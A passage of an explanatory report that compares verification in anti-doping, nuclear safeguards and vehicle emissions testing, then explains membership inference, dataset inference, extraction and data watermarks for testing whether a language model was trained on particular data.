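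Two other safeguards protect against laboratory mistakes. At collection, the athlete's urine goes into two sealed bottles, A and B. The laboratory tests A, and the athlete can ask for B to be tested to confirm a positive result. Authorities can also keep samples for up to ten years and retest them with newer methods. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) checks the laboratories by sending them samples whose contents it knows, some disguised as ordinary athletes' samples. A laboratory that misses a drug, or reports one that isn't there, can lose its accreditation.

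### Sochi and the broken chain of custody

These safeguards work only if the bottle holds the urine the athlete gave and the laboratory reports what it finds. Neither was true in Russia. *The independent person report* (McLaren, 2016), an investigation for WADA, found that the Moscow laboratory made positive results disappear and that the Ministry of Sport directed the scheme with help from the FSB security service.

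At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, officials opened sealed bottles at night and replaced the urine of doped athletes with clean urine. The laboratory tested the clean urine the next day and found no signs of doping, KCUR (2016) reports. That result was correct for the urine tested, so more sensitive instruments would not have changed it. Testing the backup B bottle would not have exposed the swap either, because officials had replaced its contents too.

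Investigators had to look for traces of the swap. In his second report, McLaren listed three kinds:

- Samples from two female ice hockey players contained male DNA.
- Samples from three medallists had salt levels that no human body could produce. The IOC's *Forensic analysis of Sochi samples* (2017) explains that officials had added salt to match the density recorded at collection.
- Samples from twelve medallists had scratches inside the caps of their B bottles.

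McLaren's team also interviewed witnesses and recovered files from hard drives.

Evidence that someone had opened a sample bottle did not prove that the athlete knew about it. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport annulled the sanctions of 28 of the 39 Russian athletes whose appeals it decided, because there was insufficient evidence against them individually. If the samples had been kept secure, ordinary drug tests might have settled many of those cases. The International Testing Agency, which began work the same year, runs doping controls for sports bodies. This separates testing from the federations and governments that want medals.

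### Nuclear material accounting

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which then verifies the declarations. Its basic tool is the material balance, which works like a stocktake:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". If a site holds only countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, MUF should be zero. A plant that handles powders and liquids will almost never get exactly zero, because every measurement has some error.

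Take an invented plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. It starts the year with 150 kg, receives 1,000 kg, ships 980 kg and ends with 158 kg:

MUF = 150 + 1,000 − 980 − 158 = 12 kg

Whether 12 kg is alarming depends on the measurement error. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for this type of plant. For the 1,000 kg that passed through, that is a standard deviation of 10 kg. Inspectors typically treat a result as significant only beyond two or three standard deviations, here 20 or 30 kg, so the 12 kg could be measurement error alone. But it is also more than the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA says could be enough to make a bomb.

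The balance is a weak test at this scale. If someone removed 8 kg, a cut-off of 20 kg would catch it only about 12% of the time. Catching it 95% of the time with the same two-standard-deviation rule would require reducing the uncertainty to about 2.2 kg. Dividing a plant into smaller accounting areas and drawing up balances more often help. Repeating the same measurement helps less, because averaging reduces random errors but not the error from an instrument that always reads slightly high.

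A thief who stays within the measurement error can leave the books alone. One who takes more has to falsify them, and then the records no longer match the containers. To find such a mismatch, inspectors measure a random sample of containers themselves. The glossary gives the number to check as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of containers, D is how many would have to be empty to yield the quantity of concern, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. With 100 containers of 2 kg each, a thief needs four to get 8 kg. For β = 5%, inspectors must measure 53. The formula assumes that the thief empties whole containers. Someone who takes a little from each leaves smaller discrepancies, so inspectors also need more precise measurements on part of the sample.

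### Seals, cameras and swabs

Inspectors can't stay at every plant all year, so they use seals and cameras to preserve what they have already established. If a seal and its container are both intact, they don't need to measure the contents again. Each seal has a unique identity, and some electronically record every opening. Inspectors examine the whole container because someone could remove material through a hole without breaking the seal. If a seal is broken, inspectors can no longer be sure what is inside and need to remeasure it, though the break doesn't prove theft.

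In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with very clean cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse the particles collected, some only a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can reveal, for instance, that a plant has enriched uranium further than its operator declared. Because the method is sensitive enough that inspectors can contaminate their own samples, they first swab their hands and clothing as a control.

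Swabs also provide evidence of past activity. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, but analysis of the IAEA's samples pointed to several separations. Even perfectly balanced accounts could not have exposed this, because they began with whatever North Korea chose to declare.

### Iraq and the complete declaration

A declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Until the early 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on material balances, container checks and seals, which mostly test correctness.

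After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered much more intrusive inspections in Iraq, a treaty member whose declared material the IAEA had inspected for years. Iraqi officials moved equipment after the chief inspector had ordered them to leave everything in place. According to a 1991 IAEA report, inspectors had photographs of the material and concluded that Iraq had been running an undeclared programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets. Iraq had also produced and separated undeclared plutonium inside facilities that the IAEA was inspecting, as Australia's delegate told an IAEA meeting that year.

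The declared material was much better protected. Iraq later admitted to a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel, which a later IAEA report described as a "readily detectable violation". So the accounting would probably have worked on the material it covered, but most of the weapons programme lay outside it. According to an IAEA article on the inspections, the press had speculated about secret work, but there was no hard information, and national governments held what little was known.

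In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to verify that countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. Its board had already confirmed that existing agreements covered all of a country's nuclear material, declared or not, but inspectors lacked enough information and access to look for undeclared material. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 provided both. Countries that adopt it report on a wider range of activities, including uranium mines, and allow inspectors into more places, where they can take environmental samples.

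The protocol binds only countries that agree to it. For those countries, the IAEA can reach a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It does so when it has reviewed all the information available to it and found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity. This is still an inference from absence of evidence, and the IAEA accepts in its glossary that absolute assurance is not possible. The inference is stronger than it was before 1991 because inspectors now look in places where a secret programme would be likely to leave traces.

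### How diesel cars passed the laboratory test

Regulators used to approve cars based on a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The fixed pattern makes results comparable between models, but it also means that manufacturers know every second of the test in advance. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the test and ran the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases.

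The evidence came from a small university study, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). The team put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. They also had two of the cars tested at the state air regulator's laboratory. The American limit was about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

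| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, under half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms.

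Several features of the study made an innocent explanation harder to believe. The team had checked the cars for fault codes and found none. The road tests began with warm engines, while the laboratory cycle includes a cold start, when emissions are normally higher. Car C showed that a diesel could stay within the limit on most roads. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, car B averaged six times the limit but met it while cruising on flat road, so its pollution controls could work outside the laboratory.

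The measurements could not show why emissions were so high, and Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars. Regulators looked into the cause and made clear that they would not certify Volkswagen's next diesel models without an adequate explanation. Volkswagen then admitted to the software in September 2015.

Illegal software was only part of the problem. ICCT (2014), a wider study by the research group that commissioned the American tests, drew on 97 trips in 15 diesel cars. The European Commission's *Clean Mobility* reports that diesel cars in Europe that met the limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre in the laboratory emitted 700 to 800 on the road on average. Even without illegal software, a manufacturer could produce a large gap by designing the pollution controls around the test cycle. The Joint Research Centre, which had been drawing attention to the gap since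 2012, cites a European Parliament investigation that blamed weak enforcement as well as weak tests.

### Road tests in Europe

Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass both an improved laboratory test and a road test with portable instruments. The road trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes and includes urban, rural and motorway driving. Traffic, hills and weather vary, and portable instruments are less precise, so the rules multiply the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor":

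road limit = conformity factor × laboratory limit

In 2018 the EU adopted a factor of 1.43, which allows a diesel car to emit 114 mg/km on the road. It had previously planned a factor of 1.5, according to *Real Driving Emissions*, a guide from AECC, the trade association for makers of exhaust-cleaning equipment. The EU tightened the factor again in 2022. Each reduction matters because a generous margin for instrument error also lets manufacturers build cars that emit more.

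One road test before approval still covers only one car on a few journeys. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) acknowledges that such a test cannot include the full range of traffic and weather, and calls for tests on cars already in use. The EU added these in-use tests in 2018, along with a new framework for approving vehicles (ICCT, 2018). Under that framework, the Commission can test cars itself and fine manufacturers, so enforcement no longer depends entirely on the national authorities that approved the cars.

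### Design rules the three fields share

**Combined checks should rely on different physical principles.** More drug tests in Sochi would only have measured the same clean urine that had been swapped in. DNA, salt levels and scratches on the bottle caps helped because the conspirators would have had to get all of those right as well. An auditor has a similar problem if a developer hands over the wrong AI model file, because every statistical test would examine that same file.

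**Samples should be unpredictable.** Nuclear inspectors choose which containers to check after the operator has declared their contents. Similarly, a developer could publish cryptographic hashes of its training records before the auditor chooses which ones to examine. However, results under varying conditions are harder to compare, and the auditor needs a margin of error that does not excuse real violations.

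**Custody needs protection from the moment of collection.** A hash is a better seal than the cap on a doping sample bottle, but it doesn't show what happened before the developer computed it. A hash made after an accusation is therefore much weaker evidence than one made during training.

**Separate institutions should do the checking.** Blind proficiency tests measure a laboratory's competence, not its honesty, and the Russian doping scheme relied on competent chemists. The diesel emissions study involved a university team, a non-profit sponsor and a state regulator's laboratory, none of which earned money from selling the cars. An AI auditor whose next contract depends on the developer is less independent.

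**Auditors should look for undeclared activity.** Training logs can be consistent with one another and still omit an entire training run. To find it, an auditor needs evidence from outside the logs, such as electricity use, chip purchases or the testimony of former staff.

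## Testing after the fact whether particular data were used

Many people who suspect a developer of training on their work start looking only after the model is released, when it is too late to mark the work. An auditor then has the finished model and a copy of the disputed text, and can try three methods. Membership inference estimates from the model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. Dataset inference combines this evidence across many items. In extraction, the auditor tries to get the model to reproduce the text itself.

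### Membership inference step by step

The method began as a way to measure privacy leaks. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained one model to recognise how another model's predictions on its training data differ from its predictions on other data. One of the datasets they tested came from hospital records, where the mere presence of a patient's record is sensitive.

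For a language model, the usual starting point is the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text:

loss(x) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it)

T is the number of tokens in the text x. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats per token. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the simplest test classifies x as training data when its loss is below a fixed cut-off.

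That test works badly because some texts are easier to predict than others. A standard legal disclaimer has a low loss whether or not the developer used that particular copy, while a page of serial numbers may have a high loss even if the developer did use it. In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), the remedy is to ask whether the loss is surprisingly low for that particular item. The best way to find out is to train reference models without the item and see how they score it. The auditor takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their losses and calculates

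z = (μ − loss) / σ

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.10 on a news article, and reference models trained without the article average 2.30 with a standard deviation of 0.08 (invented figures). The model's loss is then 2.5 standard deviations below the average (z = 2.5). If the losses follow a bell curve, only about 0.6% of models trained without the article would have a loss this low. An auditor who reports a match whenever z exceeds 2.33 accepts a false positive rate of 1%. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) introduced LiRA, a well-known version of this test.

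Training even one reference model of the necessary size can be too expensive, so researchers have devised substitutes that need only the model under test. One divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed length, a rough measure of how predictable the text is. Another, Min-K%, uses only the least predictable tokens, because a model can predict common phrases without having trained on the text.

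Researchers often summarise the quality of such tests as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen item from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen item that wasn't in it. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### When the test detects the date

To measure an AUC, researchers need items they know a developer used and others they know it did not. A popular benchmark, WikiMIA, sorted Wikipedia text by date. Text from before 2023 counted as used, and text from after 2023 could not have been used because the models under test were older.

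In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed what was wrong with this. Min-K% had an AUC close to 0.7 on WikiMIA. They then tested it on Pythia, a family of open research models, using Wikipedia text from the training and held-out parts of the Pile, a public text collection. The AUC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

They also replaced the half of WikiMIA presumed to be training data with text held out of training. The AUC was still 0.7, although neither half now contained any training data. The test was detecting the age of the text, since new names and events are harder for an older model to predict. Differences in topic or style can mislead the test in the same way.

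Tests for whether a text was used in training have mostly done poorly when the used and unused texts are otherwise alike. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper about detecting test questions in training data, cites a study by Duan and colleagues in which single-item tests on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights did barely better than chance. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the huge amount of training text, most of it used about once, and to near-duplicates that make it unclear whether a text counts as used.

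### Pooling weak signals with dataset inference

A signal too weak to identify one document may still show up in the average of many. Suppose the scores of used and unused texts differ by d standard deviations on average. In a test on matched pairs, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

where 1.645 sets the false positive rate at 5% and 0.842 sets the sensitivity at 80%. If d is 0.1, which is useless for judging a single text, about 620 pairs are enough.

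Maini and colleagues adapted this idea to language models. An author brings two sets of text: published work that the developer may have used, and comparable work that the developer could not have had, such as unpublished drafts. The auditor splits each set in half and proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate 52 different membership scores for every text.
2. Use the first halves to fit a formula that weights the scores according to how well they separate the two sets.
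3. Apply the formula to the second halves and use a t-test to check whether the published texts look more like training data.

The split matters because a formula tested on the same texts used to fit it would pick up differences due only to chance. On all 20 parts of the Pile, the procedure distinguished training text from held-out text with p-values below 0.1, using up to 1,000 texts of each kind. It gave no false positives when both sets were held-out text. A cut-off of 0.1 would be lenient for an accusation, though many of the p-values were far smaller.

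The method depends on the second set not having been used in training and otherwise resembling the first. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) extends the procedure to single long documents by pooling scores from their parts, but it fits its formula on 1,000 texts known to be used and 1,000 known to be unused. An outsider testing a closed model rarely has either. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating the unused set artificially. The auditor must then make sure the test is not just detecting the difference between human and machine writing.

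### Why the false positive rate is unknown

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better benchmarks alone would not solve the problem. To measure the false positive rate, an auditor would have to retrain the model repeatedly without the disputed text and count how often the test still reported a match. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data, and they couldn't afford the retraining even if they did.

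Auditors usually estimate a test's false positive rate by running it on other texts with the one model they have, which doesn't measure how often the test would flag models trained without the text in question. If half of all models trained without a certain poem happened to have a low loss on it, but a high loss on every comparison text, an auditor using a test that flags low loss would estimate a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate for the poem is 50%.

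Zhang and colleagues also find faults with each usual source of unused text. Text published after training differs in date from the training data. An auditor can reduce this difference by comparing items from just before and just after the model's cut-off date, but the results then apply only to items from that short period. The developer may have collected that source a year before the cut-off, in which case none of the test items were used, even if older ones were. Some developers also add data from after the official cut-off, so items assumed to be unused may have been used.

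Unpublished drafts are usually less polished than the final version. Publication also changes what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia and reviews, but not on any page of the books, will still predict the "Harry Potter" version better, because that name appears in thousands of other texts in the training data even though she chose it at random. A canary, a random marker that the owner puts in the data before release, avoids this problem as long as nobody repeats it elsewhere.

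This argument shows that an outsider cannot guarantee a low false positive rate for ordinary text, but not how large the errors are in practice. Measuring them requires comparing models trained with and without the same documents.

### The OLMo 2 experiment

In October 2026, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues reported such an experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights that the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) had released together with its training data and checkpoints. AI2 had trained it on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a second stage. Banaei and colleagues repeated the second stage from the same checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced 0.135% of the tokens with 7,814 documents of their own. AI2's original run served as the control.

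The team paired documents of similar length and difficulty from the same type of source, then tossed a coin to decide which one in each pair to insert. The main results concern 4,832 pairs of scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, where the chosen document was inserted once. The team had searched all the earlier training data and removed candidates that shared a passage of at least 40 words with it.

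For each document they calculated

gain(d) = L(new model, d) − L(control, d)

where L is the average log-probability per token, or the loss with its sign reversed. They then subtracted the partner's gain from the inserted document's gain. The average difference was 0.0221 nats per token, which means that a single use made each token about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs.

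The effect was real, but it varied a lot between documents, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. That makes d about 0.71, and the formula above gives 13 pairs. The results also depended on how closely the auditor's reference model matched the control:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Used documents caught at a 1% false positive rate | Matched pairs needed for 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
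| None (best of seven scores) | 0.566 | 1.6% | Not reported |
| The checkpoint from before the second stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Another AI2 run with the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The control itself | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

Even with an ideal reference, the test detected only 3.8% of the documents when judging them one at a time. Adjusting the score for the noise in each document raised the detection rate to 8.8%, and adding a separate cut-off for each type of source raised it to 31.4%. Short, formulaic texts were the easiest to detect. With separate cut-offs but no noise adjustment, the test detected 52% of StackExchange posts and 5.5% of full arXiv papers.

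Das and colleagues, whom Banaei and colleagues cite, had earlier found that simple classifiers with no access to the model outperformed the reported membership tests on several published benchmarks. The top row of the table fits that result.

ArXiv papers made up about 90% of the inserted tokens, and arXiv papers that were never inserted still gained 0.0421 nats per token, more than the 0.0232 attributable to a paper's own insertion. An auditor who compared unused arXiv papers with unused StackExchange posts would be measuring this shift in subject matter. In simulated audits of 13 unused arXiv papers, the test wrongly reported a match more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers makes this error worse because the bias does not average out.

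**Repetition made detection much easier.** The team inserted some arXiv papers several times:

| Copies in training | Average effect (nats per token) | Caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

The effect kept growing almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. Each level from two to eight copies had only about 100 pairs, so one or two unused papers determined the 1% cut-off and the detection rates are rough. Still, a widely copied work should be far easier to test for than an obscure one.

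**The traces faded during training.** Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates kept at most about 21% of their peak effect. They were still about as detectable at the end as documents inserted late, because training steps were larger early on and the early documents therefore left stronger traces at first. A different schedule of step sizes could change this.

**Most of the average effect remained after post-training.** Post-training is the process that turns a raw model into an assistant. Banaei and colleagues applied AI2's full recipe, from fine-tuning on example answers to reinforcement learning, to both the new model and the control. At the stage matching AI2's released assistant, 89% of the average effect remained, but the AUC had fallen from 0.767 to 0.697. Because d fell to 0.55, an auditor would need about 21 pairs instead of 13, by the formula above. Post-training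 also partly changed which documents showed the effect.

These figures are close to a best case for the tests used. Each inserted document started at the beginning of a 4,096-token window, which may make detection easier, and no real auditor has a control run like AI2's. The scores also require token probabilities, which an auditor can get only from the weights or a suitable interface. The experiment covers one small model and one training stage, and the team added the collection-level and post-training analyses after writing its plan. But the gap between judging one document and judging a matched collection is so large that these details are unlikely to explain it.

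### Near-duplicates can trigger false matches

News agencies sell the same story to many newspapers, and websites copy pages with small changes. A developer may therefore have trained on a near-duplicate of the disputed text but not on that exact copy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested all four combinations, with the exact text present in or absent from the training data and its near-duplicates present or absent.

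Researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model 128 times on news articles, randomly including or excluding each article they would test for. For 200 of these articles, the news collection also contained near-duplicates. They set the test's false positive rate at 1%, using models trained on neither the article nor its near-duplicates. When a model was trained on the near-duplicates but not the article itself, the test reported a match 99.7% of the time. Articles without near-duplicates rarely triggered a false match, so miscalibration alone does not explain the result.

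The overall false positive rate depends on how common such relatives are:

overall rate = (1 − π) × a + π × b

Here π is the share of unused articles that have a relative in training, a is the false positive rate for unused articles without one, and b is the rate for those with one. If one unused article in ten has a relative in training, a nominal false positive rate of 1% becomes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 10.9%.

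Developers often remove near-duplicates before training, but this did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues removed texts that were at least 80% similar, measured by the share of five-token sequences they had in common, and trained again. Among articles whose remaining relatives were 50% to 80% similar, false matches still occurred in 92% to 99% of cases, although the nominal rate was 5%. A stricter cut-off reduced false matches to 5%, but the test then detected none of the training articles that had no relatives in the training data, compared with 34% before.

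Liu and colleagues conclude that the auditor should report that the model was trained on the text or something very close to it, and make no finding on whether it was trained on the exact copy. Their tests detected closely related text in the training data very reliably, with an AUC of 0.98. These experiments used fine-tuning, which tends to leave clearer traces than pre-training, so the error rates may differ for pre-training data.

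This limitation matters more for some claims than for others. For a novelist who wants to show that a developer used her chapter, evidence that it used a near-identical copy may be enough. But if a newspaper accuses a developer of scraping its website, and the developer replies that it licensed the same story from a news agency, the test cannot show which source the developer used.

### Reworded text can escape detection

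*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these tests would be reliable in a dispute where the developer has a reason to hide what it used. The researchers fine-tuned models on text from five sources and tried nine membership tests. The tests detected some signal when the training text had its original wording, but became much weaker when the researchers trained on reworded versions with the same meaning, even though the models had still learned the content.

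Liu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they replaced the near-duplicates with paraphrases, false matches fell from 99.7% to 10%. Because the tests mostly detect exact wording, they can wrongly flag an unused article if the training data include a close copy, and miss a used article if someone has rewritten it.

A developer may train on reworded text without meaning to conceal its source. Some developers use synthetic text from older models, as OpenAI says it did for GPT-6 Astra, and such text can restate a source in new words. Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference is not enough on its own for a copyright audit. To cover reworded material, an auditor needs the training records, including the originals the developer used to make any rewritten or synthetic text.

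### What verbatim extraction proves

Extraction avoids much of the uncertainty about the false positive rate. If a model produces a long, distinctive passage word for word, chance is a poor explanation. Zhang and colleagues express this as a rough bound:

false positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible outputs

Suppose a passage has 50 tokens and each position could plausibly hold either of only two tokens. That gives 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible passages. If all are equally likely, the probability of a chance match in 1,000 prompts is about one in a trillion. With eight tokens there are only 256 possibilities, so 1,000 prompts would make a chance match likely.

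To test whether a model was trained on a passage by prompting the model to reproduce it, the auditor has to choose a passage that is long and hard to guess, and count every prompt, including the ones that failed. The prompt must not contain the passage or make it easy to infer. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", or repeats a string it was asked to repeat, the output is not evidence about its training data. The auditor should also turn off web search, since the system could otherwise copy the passage from a web page.

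Zhang and colleagues cite an example from the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which ChatGPT continued the opening of a news report with the article's own words. This kind of evidence shows that the training data contained the passage or a copy of it, but not that the developer used the whole article or took it from the newspaper's site.

A model's ability to summarise a book is much weaker evidence that it was trained on the book's text. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model could learn to do that from reviews and Wikipedia.

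Courts may not need technical evidence. According to Ertan and colleagues, the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any analysis of the model's behaviour.

### What a positive or negative result supports

Screening many documents produces mostly false accusations for the same reason that screening many models does. If the developer used ten of 1,000 documents, a test with a sensitivity of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% gives about one correct match and ten false ones. A general way to weigh a positive result is

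odds after the test = odds before the test × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

Here the odds that the document was used rise from 10:990 to about 1:10. If a leaked file list had already made it as likely as not that the document was used, the same result would raise the odds to 10:1. A positive result for a single document is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is strong only when combined with other evidence. This calculation assumes that the 1% false-positive rate is correct, and near-duplicates or a poor comparison set can easily make it wrong.

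If a test on a collection is positive, the auditor can say that the developer probably trained on a substantial part of the collection, or on close copies, provided that the unused texts in the comparison match it in date, subject and style. The result doesn't identify which documents the developer used.

A negative result for one document is very weak evidence that the document wasn't used in training. Failure to extract a passage is also very weak evidence, since a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

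For a collection, the value of a negative result depends on what the test could have detected. Under the conditions of the OLMo 2 experiment, a test on 30 matched pairs would miss only about 1% of models trained on the entire collection. If the developer had used a tenth of the documents, the average effect would be about ten times smaller, and detecting it even 80% of the time would require more than 1,200 pairs. An auditor can therefore report the test's sensitivity and say that it found no sign that the developer used most of the collection in its original wording. This result does not confirm a developer's claim that it used none of the collection.

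## Marking data before release so that its use can be proved

By marking data before release, its owner can give an auditor a test with a known false positive rate, which tests on ordinary text lack. The owner picks one marker uniformly at random from a large set, publishes it with the data, and keeps the others private. Researchers call such a marker a canary or a data watermark.

### The rank test

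Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings, hides one of them in the code of every article on its website, and keeps the other 999 private. Later, an auditor measures the probability a model assigns to each string.

If the training did not depend on which string the publisher drew, the odds are the same as if the publisher had drawn it after training. The published string is then a random pick from 1,000 strings whose scores are already fixed, so it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000.

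Let m be the number of unseen markers and b the number of those that score at least as high as the published one. The published marker then ranks b + 1 out of m + 1, and the chance of a rank that good or better is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

The 1 in the numerator counts the published marker, so the p-value cannot be zero. Ties count against the owner. With 999 unseen markers, p is 1/1,000, or 0.001, if the published marker ranks first, and 0.01 if it ranks tenth.

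Zhang and colleagues prove that if the auditor reports a match whenever the published marker is among the top k of N, the false positive rate is at most k/N. This bound holds even for a model that behaves strangely, because the probability comes from the owner's random draw of the marker and not from the training. The auditor needs no control model and no knowledge of the other training data.

The proof requires that the marker be chosen uniformly at random and that the choice affect the model only if the developer used the marked data. The second condition fails if other people repeat the marker, as they did with Harry Potter's name, so a meaningless string in a page's code is safer.

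The test's sensitivity depends on how far training raises the published marker's score above the other markers' scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, an auditor who requires p ≤ 0.01 will detect about 37% of models trained on the marked data when the increase is two standard deviations, and about 95% when it is four.

### Random strings

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) appended one random string to many documents and trained small models on them. With 100 million tokens of training text, marking more than about 200 documents did little to strengthen the signal further. Longer strings kept strengthening it, because averaging over more tokens makes the scores of the unseen strings vary less. The signal weakened with more training data but stayed strong when the model was also larger.

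They ran a test at realistic scale on BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, using hashes that people had posted on the programming site StackExchange. A good hash looks like a random string, so the team could compare each one with freshly generated strings of the same length. Detection was reliable for hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the training data. Some of the 128-character hashes stood out by more than ten standard deviations after as few as 12 occurrences. Two others were weak despite occurring many times, because most of their occurrences were in a single document. An owner should therefore spread a marker over many documents.

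Converting a gap of ten standard deviations into a tiny p-value assumes that the bell curve holds far out in the tail. The rank test makes no such assumption, and with 999 unseen markers its p-value can't go below 0.001.

How strong a trace a canary leaves also depends on the type of string. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) retrained OLMo 2 1B on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments during that one run. Canaries made of rare tokens left the strongest traces, followed by model-generated text and then random tokens. Repeating a rare-token canary 16 times instead of once doubled the measured privacy leakage. Ordinary text that appeared only once gave no signal.

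One marker, random noise added to the numerical form in which the model receives the text, did even better than rare tokens after a single use. Only the developer can add this noise, during training, so an owner acting alone cannot use it. A cooperative developer could add it to chosen data so that an auditor can trace them.

### Natural-looking sentences and invented facts

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to catch copiers. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea on a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, by inserting generated sequences into public-domain books, one sequence per book. Sequences repeated 100 times were undetectable. Sequences of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75, which is modest for so much repetition. A thousand copies add 100,000 tokens, roughly doubling the length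 of an average book in the collection. Less predictable sequences were easier to detect, with an AUC of about 0.8 compared with 0.65 for the most predictable ones.

An invented fact can be repeated in different words. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) made up a dish called Heritage Pie and drew its country of origin and three ingredients at random from lists. They had a language model write many different documents about it. To test a trained model, they compared its score for the combination they had drawn with its scores for 1,000 other random combinations.

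In a small model trained on 100 million tokens, 256 such documents were enough for a significant result. The team also trained OLMo-7B, which had already been trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, on another 100 million tokens that included 1,000 of the documents. The true combination scored 5.4 standard deviations better than the average alternative, and 4.6 better after the model was fine-tuned on question-answering.

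This type of marker also works when a company's service returns only text. When asked about the pie, the fine-tuned model gave the correct detail 76.5% of the time, far more often than chance would explain. The drawback is that the owner publishes false information. Cui and colleagues suggest hiding it from human visitors. This also makes people less likely to repeat it, which would undermine the independence the test needs.

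### Statistical watermarks in generated text

If a language model writes the text, the owner can spread the marker over the model's word choices. Before each token, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a random split of the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list. The generator then adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token, which multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ (about 7.4 for δ = 2). As a result, green tokens appear more often than they would by chance, though readers don't notice.

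A model trained on such text becomes slightly more likely to produce the same green tokens. To detect this, the auditor counts green tokens in the model's output. If half the vocabulary is green, an unrelated model should produce about 5,000 green tokens in 10,000 independent tokens, with a standard deviation of 50, so a count of 5,200 would be four standard deviations above the expected count. The auditor has to leave out passages that the model may be copying from the prompt.

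*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) describes this test. On a model trained on no watermarked text, the p-values averaged about 0.5, or slightly less. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that covers the same test, gives their standard deviation as about 0.28. Evenly spread p-values would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the false positive rate looks right, although this check used only one model and varied the test settings.

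Zhang and colleagues report that the method works when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. A developer who fine-tunes on a chatbot's answers could plausibly reach that share. But 5% of the 4 trillion tokens in OLMo 2 1B's first training stage would be 200 billion tokens, far more than most publishers own.

### Random choices between paraphrases

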